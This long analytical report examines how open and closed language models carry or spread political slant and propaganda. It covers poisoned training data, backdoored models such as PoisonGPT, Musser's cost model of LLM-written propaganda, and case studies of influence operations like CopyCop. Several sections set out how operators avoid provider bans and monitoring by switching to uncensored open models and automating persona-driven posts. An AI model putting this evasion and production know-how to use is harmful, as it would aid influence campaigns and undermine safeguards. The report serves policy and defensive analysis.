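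Instructions like this don't require open weights, because customers of many closed models can write them too. Changing a model's weights does require them to be open, unless the provider sells fine-tuning, but few businesses have much reason to make the effort. A company that wants a model for coding or customer service may never ask it about Taiwan, and Colville and colleagues argue that the cost of retraining discourages developers from doing it thoroughly. Banks may care more. According to Albergotti, financial firms worry about how a Chinese model would describe risks in China's property market.

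Removing only the refusals could leave some users worse off, because they may mistake a fluent answer that takes Beijing's side for a neutral one.

### Propaganda absorbed from public text

The last row of Ko's table is for Bolt, a model from an American company. Bolt's answers clearly favoured Taiwan's position in English and in traditional characters, but were close to neutral in simplified ones. For the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC", the probability of a yes was 0.91 in simplified characters and 0.06 in traditional ones, though the words were the same. On three similar pairs about other countries, the script made almost no difference.

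Bolt may have learned this from web text. Ko found that in 740,000 web documents, text about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters. But NVIDIA also trained Bolt on some data generated with Chinese models, and nobody outside the company can tell which source mattered more.

The pattern extends beyond one model and one country. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced text coordinated by the Chinese state into public training data, ran training experiments, and tested commercial models. They also compared 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. Tech Policy Press reports that when models were asked in a country's own language, they portrayed its government more favourably if that government had more control over the media. This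 is only a correlation, and the researchers suspect it results from ordinary training rather than deliberate manipulation. Fortune (2026) also notes that the evidence doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) think Russia's Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles, is almost certainly meant to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, from April 2026, reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still small compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release of Common Crawl.

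DFRLab then tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model could continue word for word. DFRLab could not properly test Pravda articles, because the network published most of them after the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, so the test gives no evidence that Llama learned from Pravda. The model did reproduce two other pieces of state media almost exactly: a 2023 article from Russia's RT with a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and a press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN.

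Common Crawl had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of the site's articles. Meta's filters may have removed them from the training data, or the model may have learned their claims without memorising the wording. Conversely, a model that can recite the RT article may still call its claim false when asked about it.

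DFRLab nevertheless expects Pravda's articles to skew future models, and says that only complete retraining can fix a model that has absorbed them. Both claims go beyond the evidence. DFRLab cites the 250-document study to show how little text is needed, but the models in that study learned to output gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to express a political belief. Graf and colleagues did plant a preference, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most of it from their small models.

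Developers can also filter the text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates. Text about gay rights, for instance, will mostly reflect the state's view even if no propagandist wrote it.

A chatbot can also repeat propaganda it finds on the web, even if that propaganda isn't in its weights. In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Of 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% and Mistral in 71%.

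GDI's test shows how the models do when search results are at their worst, so these figures don't mean that chatbots repeat Kremlin claims in seven of every ten answers about Russia. GDI built its questions from "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it hadn't, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report and a search led mainly to Russian sources.

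The models didn't always endorse the claims they repeated. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence of a Russian capture to stating the capture as fact.

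Blocking known propaganda sites from search results may not stop a model from agreeing with their claims. GDI tried blocking 191 such sites in Claude's searches, and they almost disappeared from the results. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 and 13 out of 34), perhaps because other sites had repeated it. The sample was too small to be sure.

### What open release changes

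Open release adds the risk that a stranger will alter a trusted model to give politically slanted answers when it sees a hidden trigger, then upload it again. PoisonGPT's makers uploaded an altered model that stated one false fact. A dishonest provider of a closed model can produce slant without a backdoor by attaching a secret instruction about a politician to every request, and can remove it at any time. Testing with a list of names works on both open and closed models because it requires only the model's answers.

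Open release makes the most difference to built-in slant, which it can both reduce and spread. Anyone can measure the slant and try to train it out, which customers of a closed model often can't do. But the slant also spreads to products whose users don't know where the model came from. Colville and colleagues report that Qwen was the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, and that the licences of Chinese models generally don't require a company to name the model it used. Since most companies that build on these models have little reason to look for political slant, open release probably spreads more of it than it removes. It is less clear how much this matters, because the rates CAISI found in English were so low.

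Propaganda in public text reaches both open and closed models, and a chatbot that searches the web can repeat it whether or not its weights are public. DFRLab expects developers of open models to be more exposed because they rely more on public archives and often filter them less carefully. Open models are also easier to check. DFRLab could run its test on Llama because Meta had published a version without chat training, but the same test doesn't work on a finished chatbot such as ChatGPT.

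## What it costs to produce propaganda with open and closed models

To run an influence operation, a propagandist needs affordable text that suits the campaign, from a model they won't lose access to. Unlike a backdoor attack, this doesn't require planting anything in the model. The marginal risk of open release depends partly on how much it lowers the cost of producing that text.

### Which stages a model makes cheaper

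*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four things a propagandist needs: a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that will believe it. Only the first two concern the model. The table below applies this analysis to the stages of an operation.

| Stage | What a language model can make cheaper | What stays expensive or difficult |
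|---|---|---|
| Choosing a message | Drafting versions for different audiences | Deciding what the campaign is for and whom it should reach |
| Writing | Posts, comments and long articles in the audience's own idiom | Checking the text, if quality matters |
| Making accounts and sites | Life stories for invented people, articles to fill a fake news site | Getting accounts past a platform's checks and keeping them running |
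| Distribution | Replies that keep a conversation going | Reaching real people and getting other outlets to repeat the material |
| Checking results | Trying more versions on one platform before using them on others | Finding out whether anyone changed their mind |

Writing as someone else is slow, and operators who take shortcuts get caught. Goldstein and colleagues report that Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site about Syria, and that an editor at another publication noticed its invented journalists plagiarising one another. Identical posts have also exposed networks of automated accounts. A language model can word each post differently at almost no extra cost, so operators no longer need to copy text.

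Conversation is another task that used to require paid staff. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), models debated study participants for about 15 minutes each, and each debate cost less than half a cent. Human labour would have cost 28 to 147 times as much, depending on which reports of pay at scam and propaganda operations one uses. This comparison leaves out the cost of finding people to talk to.

A later simulation, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), used Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion weights, to run all the stages of campaigns on an artificial social network. The simulated public's average opinions moved in the intended direction by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the simulator supplied the accounts, there was one operator for every ten members of the public, and the researchers wrote the rule that determined how far a post could move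 an opinion. They say the results don't estimate real persuasion.

### Musser's model of the cost of writing

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates costs for the writing stage only. It compares paying people to write short posts with paying them to review posts that a language model has written.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
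| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| α | How many times faster a person can review a post than write one | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC | Cost of running the model to produce one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
| P | Cost of getting round a ban by the provider | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages | $6.84 |
| p | Share of the model's posts that are good enough to use | left open | |
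| λ | Chance, for each post, that the provider detects the misuse | left open | |
| FC | One-off cost of obtaining and fine-tuning an open model | $600 in one example | |

The cost of *n* usable posts is then

by hand: n · w/L

with an open model: (n/p) · (w/(αL) + IC) + FC

with a monitored closed model: (n/p) · (w/(αL) + IC + λP)

Dividing by *p* accounts for the posts that reviewers throw away. Open and closed models differ only in the fixed cost, which the operator pays once, and in λP, the expected cost of bans, which the operator pays on every post.

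Suppose an operator wants 10 million posts and 75% of the model's output is usable. For comparison, Musser estimates from data Twitter released that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021. At the midpoints, a post written by hand costs $5.47/15, or 36.5 cents, so the campaign costs $3.65 million. With an open model, each post costs 1 cent to produce and 6.1 cents to review. Dividing the total by 0.75 gives 9.4 cents per usable post, or about $944,000 for the campaign. The operator saves $2.7 million, or 74%.

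Musser drew values at random from the ranges 10,000 times instead of using midpoints. The average saving was $3 million, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The range is wide because the inputs are poor. The wages and output come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations between 2014 and 2022, and the reviewing speed comes from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code.

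The model can also be fairly unreliable and still save money. With no monitoring and no fixed cost, it beats writing by hand when

p > 1/α + IC · L/w

which is 19% at the midpoints. The average over the random draws was 25%, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. Reviewers work so much faster than writers that an operator can discard about three posts in four and still break even.

These savings apply only to writing. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content, and Kapoor and colleagues suspected the same. If writing takes up a fifth of an operation's budget, cutting writing costs by 74% reduces the whole budget by only about 15%.

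### Why monitoring deters little once an open model exists

If the operator's only alternative is to write by hand, monitoring can in principle remove the whole saving. In the example above, the provider would have to detect misuse in about 3% of posts. The average rate needed in Musser's simulation is 4%. CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists*, a summary for policymakers, describes a rate of 10% as extremely hard to achieve, though lower rates still cost the operator something.

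An operator who can download a model of similar quality has a better alternative than writing by hand. If p₁ is the reliability of the closed model and p₂ that of the open one, and if obtaining the open model costs nothing, the closed model is cheaper only while

λP < (w/(αL) + IC) · (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

If the closed model's output is usable 75% of the time and the open model's 70%, the operator should switch to the open model once bans come more often than about once every 1,350 posts. Better detection beyond that point adds no further cost, because the operator is already using the open model. Monitoring can therefore add at most about $67,000 to the cost of a campaign that saves millions.

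Musser gives a similar result for an open model that performs 90% as well as the closed one, where ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000. A later list in the paper gives $740,000 for what appears to be the 75% and 70% case, with a range up to $3 million. The formula doesn't support this. Even with the most expensive inputs in the table, it gives about $930,000, so the lower figures are probably right.

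Monitoring has more effect on small campaigns. If an operator spends $600 to fine-tune an open model, and monitoring of an equally good closed model detects misuse in 0.1% of posts, the open model becomes cheaper only after roughly 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch, at an assumed cost of $4.6 million, would pay off only beyond about 410 million posts, so Musser concludes that even states have little economic reason to do it. Most propagandists who want an unmonitored model will therefore depend on one that someone else has released.

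The formulas also show how much more money an open model saves than a closed model of equal quality. At a detection rate of 0.1%, the 10 million posts cost about $1.04 million with the closed model and about $91,000 less with the open one, so most of the saving comes from using a language model at all. At 1%, the open model saves about $912,000 more than the closed one, so open release undoes a substantial safeguard. Musser doesn't estimate the detection rate providers actually achieve, so the size of the extra saving is unknown.

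Musser's estimate of the penalty for a ban may also be too low, because it includes only the staff time needed to resume work. A provider that spots a campaign might also expose it and help platforms find its accounts. An operator who fears that would pay much more than $67,000 to avoid being exposed.

### The calculation with 2026 prices

When Musser wrote, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for output from its most powerful model. In September 2026 it released a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. At those prices, a 500-token prompt and a 40-token post together cost $0.00007. Even with Astra, OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6 model, they would cost $0.007 at the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which is still below the midpoint from 2023. (A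 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers would cost more.)

The table compares the worked example with an updated version. The update uses Luna's price for both open and closed models and assumes that 95% of posts are usable, which is a guess based on how much models have improved. Wages and reviewing speed stay the same. The rows without reviewers assume that the operator posts everything the model writes.

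| How the operator produces 10 million posts | 2023 inputs | 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $3,650,000 | $3,650,000 |
| Open model, with reviewers | $944,000 | $641,000 |
| Closed model, with reviewers, 0.1% detection | $1,035,000 | $713,000 |
| Closed model, with reviewers, 1% detection | $1,856,000 | $1,360,000 |
| Open model, no reviewers | $100,000 | $700 |
| Closed model, no reviewers, 0.1% detection | $168,000 | $69,000 |

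Lower prices change little for an operation with reviewers, because running the model was already a small part of the cost and nearly all of the remaining cost is wages. The reliability a model needs to break even falls only from 19% to 17%, since it depends mostly on how fast people review.

Monitoring deters operators less as open and closed models become similar in quality. If the closed model's output were usable 95% of the time and the open model's 93%, an operator would switch to the open model at about one ban per 5,200 posts, and monitoring could add at most $14,000 to the operator's costs. The best open and closed models probably differ less on this task than on hard benchmarks, since short political posts are not hard to write.

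Without reviewers, however, getting round bans costs almost 100 times as much as running the model, so the provider's safeguards account for nearly the whole cost of using a closed model. For a state agency, $69,000 is a small sum, but it might well deter an individual who could easily afford $700.

Some operators will want to keep their reviewers. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that articles by the older model GPT-3 were at least as persuasive as real propaganda when people edited the prompts and selected the best results. Musser suggests that full automation suits campaigns that only aim to distract, where the quality of each post matters less.

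Open release may also have made closed models cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that low-cost Chinese open-weight models put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. OpenAI attributes its September cuts to more efficient technology, so it is unclear how much competition contributed.

### A test on consumer hardware

An operator can more easily work without human reviewers if a second model checks the messages. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models on consumer hardware could both write political messages and grade them. Three of the four models that wrote messages were open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral with 24 to 30 billion parameters. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome.

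The four models replied as eight invented characters, each with a political position, a style and a tone, such as far right, aggressive and sarcastic. As each character, every model replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. It replied twice per discussion, once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 4 × 8 × 180 × 2 = 11,520 replies.

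The Alibaba model, Qwen3, then graded all of them, including its own. It scored style, tone and political stance from 1 to 5, and the average of the three measured how well a reply fitted the character:

fidelity = (style + tone + stance)/3

A separate score measured how strongly the reply expressed the assigned ideology:

ideology = 0.6 · adherence + 0.3 · intensity + 0.1 · marker

Adherence and intensity range from 1 to 5, and the marker is 1 if the reply contains themes typical of that ideology and 0 if it doesn't.

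Median fidelity was between 4.1 and 4.3, and the differences between models were small compared with those between characters. When the models had to answer a counterargument, their average ideology scores rose from 3.39–3.75 to 3.88–4.05. For the far-left and far-right characters, the share of replies that Qwen3 graded as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model. Qwen3 recorded no refusals, which puts the true rate under these conditions below about 0.03%.

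The study shows that small models can stay in character cheaply and without supervision. As Olejnik acknowledges, it doesn't measure persuasion, and it also didn't test whether anyone would read the replies. No person graded them, and none appeared on a real platform because Olejnik avoided contact with real users for ethical reasons.

The grades may be too high. In one published example, Qwen3 gave full marks for far-right politics to a sarcastic reply about whether the chicken or the egg came first, partly because it mocked "liberal mental gymnastics". An operator might find such a reply useless. The models also followed the length instruction poorly. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, but only 3% to 25% of the models' replies to the original post came within 20% of that length. High fidelity scores therefore can't be used as an estimate of *p*, the share of posts an operator would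 use.

### What safeguards cost an operator, and what removing them costs

A closed provider's trained refusals raise an operator's costs by reducing the share of usable posts. If they halved that share in the 2023 example, from 75% to 37.5%, a usable post would cost 18.9 cents instead of 9.4, which is still about half the price of writing by hand. This probably overstates the effect, since the formula counts as much review time for a refusal as for a real post. The provider's monitoring also raises costs when it leads to bans. Watermarks reduce the text's value by making it easier to detect, though, as Musser points out, they don't make it more expensive to produce.

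Keeping propagandists out altogether is harder. Goldstein and colleagues note that political actors increasingly hire marketing firms, which have legitimate reasons to use a closed model and will probably get access. Strict checks also deter paying customers, so each provider has a reason to be a little less strict than its competitors.

With an open model, the only obstacle is the model's trained refusals, and an operator can avoid those with little effort by downloading an "uncensored" copy. With a closed model, the operator has to spend time or money on evasion each time the provider detects them. The models in Olejnik's test wrote partisan replies without objecting, so there were no refusals to remove. Developers would struggle to train a model to refuse such requests without also refusing ordinary users who want help with a political argument.

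Olejnik concludes that defenders should stop relying on limits to model access and focus on detecting coordinated behaviour, tracing who is behind it and disrupting the accounts and networks it uses. The case for this is strong for short political posts, because capable models are already public, nobody can withdraw them, and switching to one costs little according to Musser's formulas.

The proposed alternative is less well supported. Olejnik suggests that defenders could recognise automated accounts by their overly consistent views and style, but the study didn't measure how consistent human users are, and many people who argue about politics online also repeat themselves. The study also didn't compare open models with monitored closed ones, so it provides no direct evidence about what access limits achieve. Olejnik describes the policy conclusions as projections.

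Limits on closed models can also be effective against operators who don't look for the cheapest option. Musser notes that in 2023 some Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because their operators had used the most convenient tool and hadn't checked the results. Other operators use open models. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) found that models from the Llama 3 family most likely wrote the articles on a network of pro-Russian websites.

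## Which models known influence operations have used

Propagandists have a reason to switch to an open model if a closed provider keeps banning them, but it is hard to tell whether they do, because an article on a fake news site rarely shows which model wrote it. When propagandists host the model themselves, investigators depend on leaks and mistakes, such as an article published with the model's message to its user still attached. One Russian network has made enough of these mistakes for researchers to trace its switch from a closed model to an open one.

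### CopyCop with a closed model

The security company Recorded Future calls this network CopyCop, and others call the wider operation Storm-1516. The company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve sites posing as American, British and French news outlets. The operators took articles from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix and had a language model translate or rewrite them with a political slant. By March 2024 the sites had published more than 19,000 articles, and new ones apparently went up automatically every hour.

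The sites had strong technical links to DCWeekly, an older disinformation site. Recorded Future identifies DCWeekly's operator as John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan said he owned the new sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

The operators repeatedly published their instructions to the model by accident. More than 90 articles on one site included a request to attack President Macron's liberal policies from a conservative position. An article on another site contained the phrase "an AI language model". From these and other markers, Recorded Future concluded that the network very likely used OpenAI's models. The leaked instructions prove only that the operators used some language model, since the same instructions could be given to any model. The stock phrase was typical of ChatGPT, but other models also produced it, so this identification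 is weaker than one based on OpenAI's own records.

*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from the propaganda site DCWeekly before and after it began using AI in September 2023. The site then published more articles and covered a wider range of topics, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

A before-and-after comparison of one site can't separate the model's effect from other changes. The operators may have adopted AI because they had already decided to expand. The war in Gaza also began within weeks, which gave any site about world politics more to cover. And since the site went from using no model to using a closed one, the study can't show whether an open model would have worked better or worse.

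Alongside its mass-produced articles, CopyCop published a smaller number of stories that people had written for a particular purpose, and these spread furthest in 2024. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles, and a single social media post about it received more than 250,000 views in a day.

### CopyCop with an open model

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network had very likely begun to host its own models. It cites Dougan's remarks at a Moscow round table in January 2025, where he said there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news", mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles on which to fine-tune Western models. That June, he told a French television crew that he didn't rely on commercial AI services,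 and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. Researchers also found a login page for a type of chat interface often used with self-hosted models on a server linked to him.

The Washington Post and the US Treasury separately linked Dougan to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and both said it paid for the servers that ran his models.

The footage, the server and the American government's findings are together good evidence of self-hosting. Dougan might have exaggerated in public, but this evidence doesn't depend on his word alone. His remarks also make it likely that the model was some version of Llama.

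The exact version is much less certain. An article from February 2025 included a message from the model giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a similar cutoff and named the two most popular uncensored versions, Dolphin and Lexi, both with 8 billion weights, as the likely candidates. Popularity is a reasonable basis for a guess, but the network could have used one of thousands of other copies or made its own. Recorded Future also acknowledges that models often misstate their cutoffs. Its report calls the underlying model Llama 3.1, although both candidates derive from the earlier Llama 3. This is probably a slip, since the March 2023 cutoff it gives for Llama 3.1 is the one Meta published for the smaller Llama 3.

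The evidence also doesn't show when the network switched, or whether it gave up closed models entirely. Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia. He may also have wanted to avoid bans, but no public evidence shows that a ban prompted the change.

### What changed after the switch

The number of sites rose sharply. Recorded Future counted at least 300 new ones in 2025, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. But sites cost little to set up, and of 35 new ones aimed at Americans, 29 had not yet carried any of the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media.

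It is unclear whether the network also published more articles. The twelve sites of 2024 averaged about 1,600 articles each. *Propaganda Forensics* collected 2,646 articles from 84 French sites over the following year, an average of about 32 each. The two averages aren't comparable, because the researchers could save only what was still online while the sites were being shut down.

Quality is also hard to compare. Recorded Future suspects that self-hosting made the network clumsier, because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Leftover text on the sites suggests that the operators struggled to get output in the format their software needed. *Propaganda Forensics* used a language model to search the French articles for similar leftovers, and it flagged 238, or 9%. One article began with a ten-point checklist confirming that the text criticised Macron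 and Zelensky, praised Putin and did not mention other media.

The 9% is approximate, because nobody checked the search against human judgement. One of the published examples, an English invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, looks like standard text from a WordPress newsletter form rather than model output. There is no equivalent rate for 2024. The network was already publishing its own instructions when it used closed models, so the mistakes alone don't show that the open model was worse.

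Nearly 10% of the French articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a collection from the mainstream French press. The operators evidently didn't have the model reword every copy.

Recorded Future measures reach with the Breakout Scale, which rates operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. At level 4 the material has reached mainstream media, at level 5 prominent people repeat it, and at level 6 it provokes a policy response or a call for violence. CopyCop's stories routinely reached levels 3 and 4 in 2025 and had reached level 5 before that. The company NewsGuard counted 34 false claims about France and Germany that Storm-1516 had spread since January 2025, with 274 million views in total (cited in Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026, *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*). That is an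 average of about 8 million views per claim, though a view can mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen.

These figures show that the network kept a large audience after the switch, but they are little help in judging the model's role. The stories that spread were mostly fake interviews, forged documents and doctored videos, which influencers then promoted. The rewritten news mainly made the sites look real. A small, outdated model can do that job, so CopyCop's experience fits the view that open models are good enough for much of this work. It doesn't show that open models made the network more effective, especially since the GRU's money could have paid for much of the expansion.

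### Identifying a model from its text

*Propaganda Forensics* also tested whether the French articles came from Llama. It used a method called RAIDAR, which relies on the fact that language models, when asked to improve a text, tend to change machine-written text less than human writing. If Llama wrote the articles, it should make few changes to them.

The researchers had seven models rewrite the propaganda and 2,385 articles from the mainstream press. Each model rewrote every article seven times, following requests such as "Polish this text in French". For each rewrite, the researchers calculated

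score = 1 − (number of single-character changes between the two texts) / (length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the model left the text unchanged, and 0 means the two texts have nothing in common. The researchers averaged the seven scores for each article and compared the averages for propaganda with those for press articles.

| Rewriting model | Related to | Did Recorded Future suspect it? | Which articles it changed less |
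|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Llama | Yes | Propaganda |
| Dolphin | Llama | Yes | Propaganda |
| Lexi | Llama | Yes | Propaganda |
| Mistral | Mistral | No | Propaganda, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr | Mistral | No | Propaganda |
| Qwen2 | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma | No | Press |

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, but they are closely related, so their results are not three independent confirmations. Mistral fitted the prediction even better. The researchers suggest that the network may have used Mistral's models too, or that Llama and Mistral produce text too similar for the test to tell apart. If the second explanation is right, the test can rule out some models but can't identify which family the network used.

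The study gives no error rate for its attribution, so it is unclear how often the test would attribute Mistral's writing to Llama, or the reverse. Estimating that rate requires articles of known origin. The researchers could have had each of the seven models write French propaganda from the leaked checklist, then counted how often the test picked the right model.

The comparison is also flawed because the propaganda and the press articles differ in more than who wrote them. For example, the propaganda contains about a third as many quotations, and a model may rewrite quotations less freely than other text. Gemma changed the propaganda *more* than the press articles, which suggests that the type of text affects the scores as well as its author.

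The differences between models were highly statistically significant, largely because the sample included about 5,000 articles. But they explained only about 3% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not. An effect that small can be detected across thousands of articles and still be almost useless for identifying which model wrote a particular one.

The researchers tested no closed models, so the test can't rule out that CopyCop was still using OpenAI's models, which it had very likely used before. Testing each model took an average of 95.5 hours on a powerful processor, which is one reason the researchers tested so few. The leftover text in the articles is still stronger evidence than the test that a language model wrote them, and Dougan's own statements are stronger evidence that the model was Llama.

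### Operations that used ChatGPT

When a propagandist uses ChatGPT, OpenAI has the account and the requests, so it doesn't have to guess from the text whether its model was used. It began publishing cases of this kind in May 2024. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) reports that none of the first operations relied on AI-written text alone, and that their main difficulty was finding an audience.

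Later cases also mostly had little impact until October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 for impact and the Iranian one 4. Few of OpenAI's earlier cases had scored above 2.

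The Russian operators worked mainly in Latin America, where they tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. They ran a front called the Social Research Center and hired local people who apparently didn't know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' original research, not model output. The operators also released faked audio, including a clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied the claim.

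ChatGPT played a surprisingly small part in a Russian influence operation that OpenAI uncovered. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used it mostly to write reports for their superiors and less often to make fakes. One report described them posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news site covered the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for him. OpenAI considered the operation the widest-reaching it had found.

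The rating therefore measures the impact of the whole operation, most of which came from impersonation and unwitting staff, not just what ChatGPT added. The operators wrote their reports to impress a boss, so those are also an unreliable guide to impact. OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, so it looked for press coverage and official responses instead.

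AI mattered more to the Iranian operation. Its operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles under the names of at least seven invented journalists, and about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. However, CyberScoop notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. At least one of the invented journalists wrote in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without review.

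### Mixed models and the DeepSeek claim

An operation may use ChatGPT for one task and other methods for the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts but not the institute's website, parts of which a Slavic-language speaker had apparently written and machine-translated. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that made videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI had exposed the group a year earlier, but publicity and bans had not stopped it.

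A closed provider sometimes learns about an influence operation's use of open models. Fox News reported in February 2025 that the operators in OpenAI's latest cases had used, or tried to use, models from Meta as well as OpenAI.

Evidence that Russian influence operations use Chinese models is weaker than some accounts suggest. Vlahčević Lisinski writes that OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found Russian-linked groups running influence campaigns with DeepSeek. This claim seems to combine two separate cases in the report. The Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The report mentions DeepSeek in connection with Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing and malicious software.

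Russian propagandists may well use DeepSeek or Qwen, which are free and more capable than an old version of Llama, but this report doesn't show that they do. Some Chinese operations have chosen American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that joined American arguments about AI. FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* quotes a remark that it was "ironic" for the operatives not to use Chinese models.

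### What a count of cases cannot prove

The table lists the cases with the clearest public information about both the model and the audience. Dates are publication dates, except for CopyCop, where they show when the activity took place.

| Date | Operation and sponsor | Model | Open or closed | How investigators identified the model | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | CopyCop; likely aligned with the Russian government | OpenAI's, very likely | Closed | Instructions and stock phrases left in articles | Over 250,000 views in a day for one post, about a story people wrote |
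| 2025 | CopyCop; very likely supported by the GRU | Uncensored Llama 3, likely | Open | Operator's remarks, television footage, a server, leftover text | Often 3 or 4 out of 6 |
| February 2025 | Attacks on the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and on the US; based in China | ChatGPT | Closed | OpenAI's account records | Little response to comments; some articles in mainstream Latin American outlets |
| June 2026 | Two operations on AI debates in the US; probably from China | ChatGPT | Closed | OpenAI's account records | No sign of a significant audience |
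| August 2026 | International Burke Institute; from Russia | ChatGPT, for promotion | Closed | OpenAI's account records | Fairly small audiences |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark; Russian, agency unknown | ChatGPT, mostly for internal reports | Closed | OpenAI's account records | 5 out of 6 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines; Iranian, apparently a firm for hire | ChatGPT | Closed | OpenAI's account records | 4 out of 6; almost 100 published articles |

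Six of the seven entries involve a closed model, but this doesn't mean that propagandists prefer them six to one. An operation appears in the table only if several things happen:

known cases = operations × P(someone detects it) × P(someone identifies the model) × P(someone publishes the finding)

The provider of a closed model can do all three. When an operation hosts its own model, someone first has to find the operation through other evidence, such as its web addresses or fake accounts, and then needs a mistake or a leak to identify the model.

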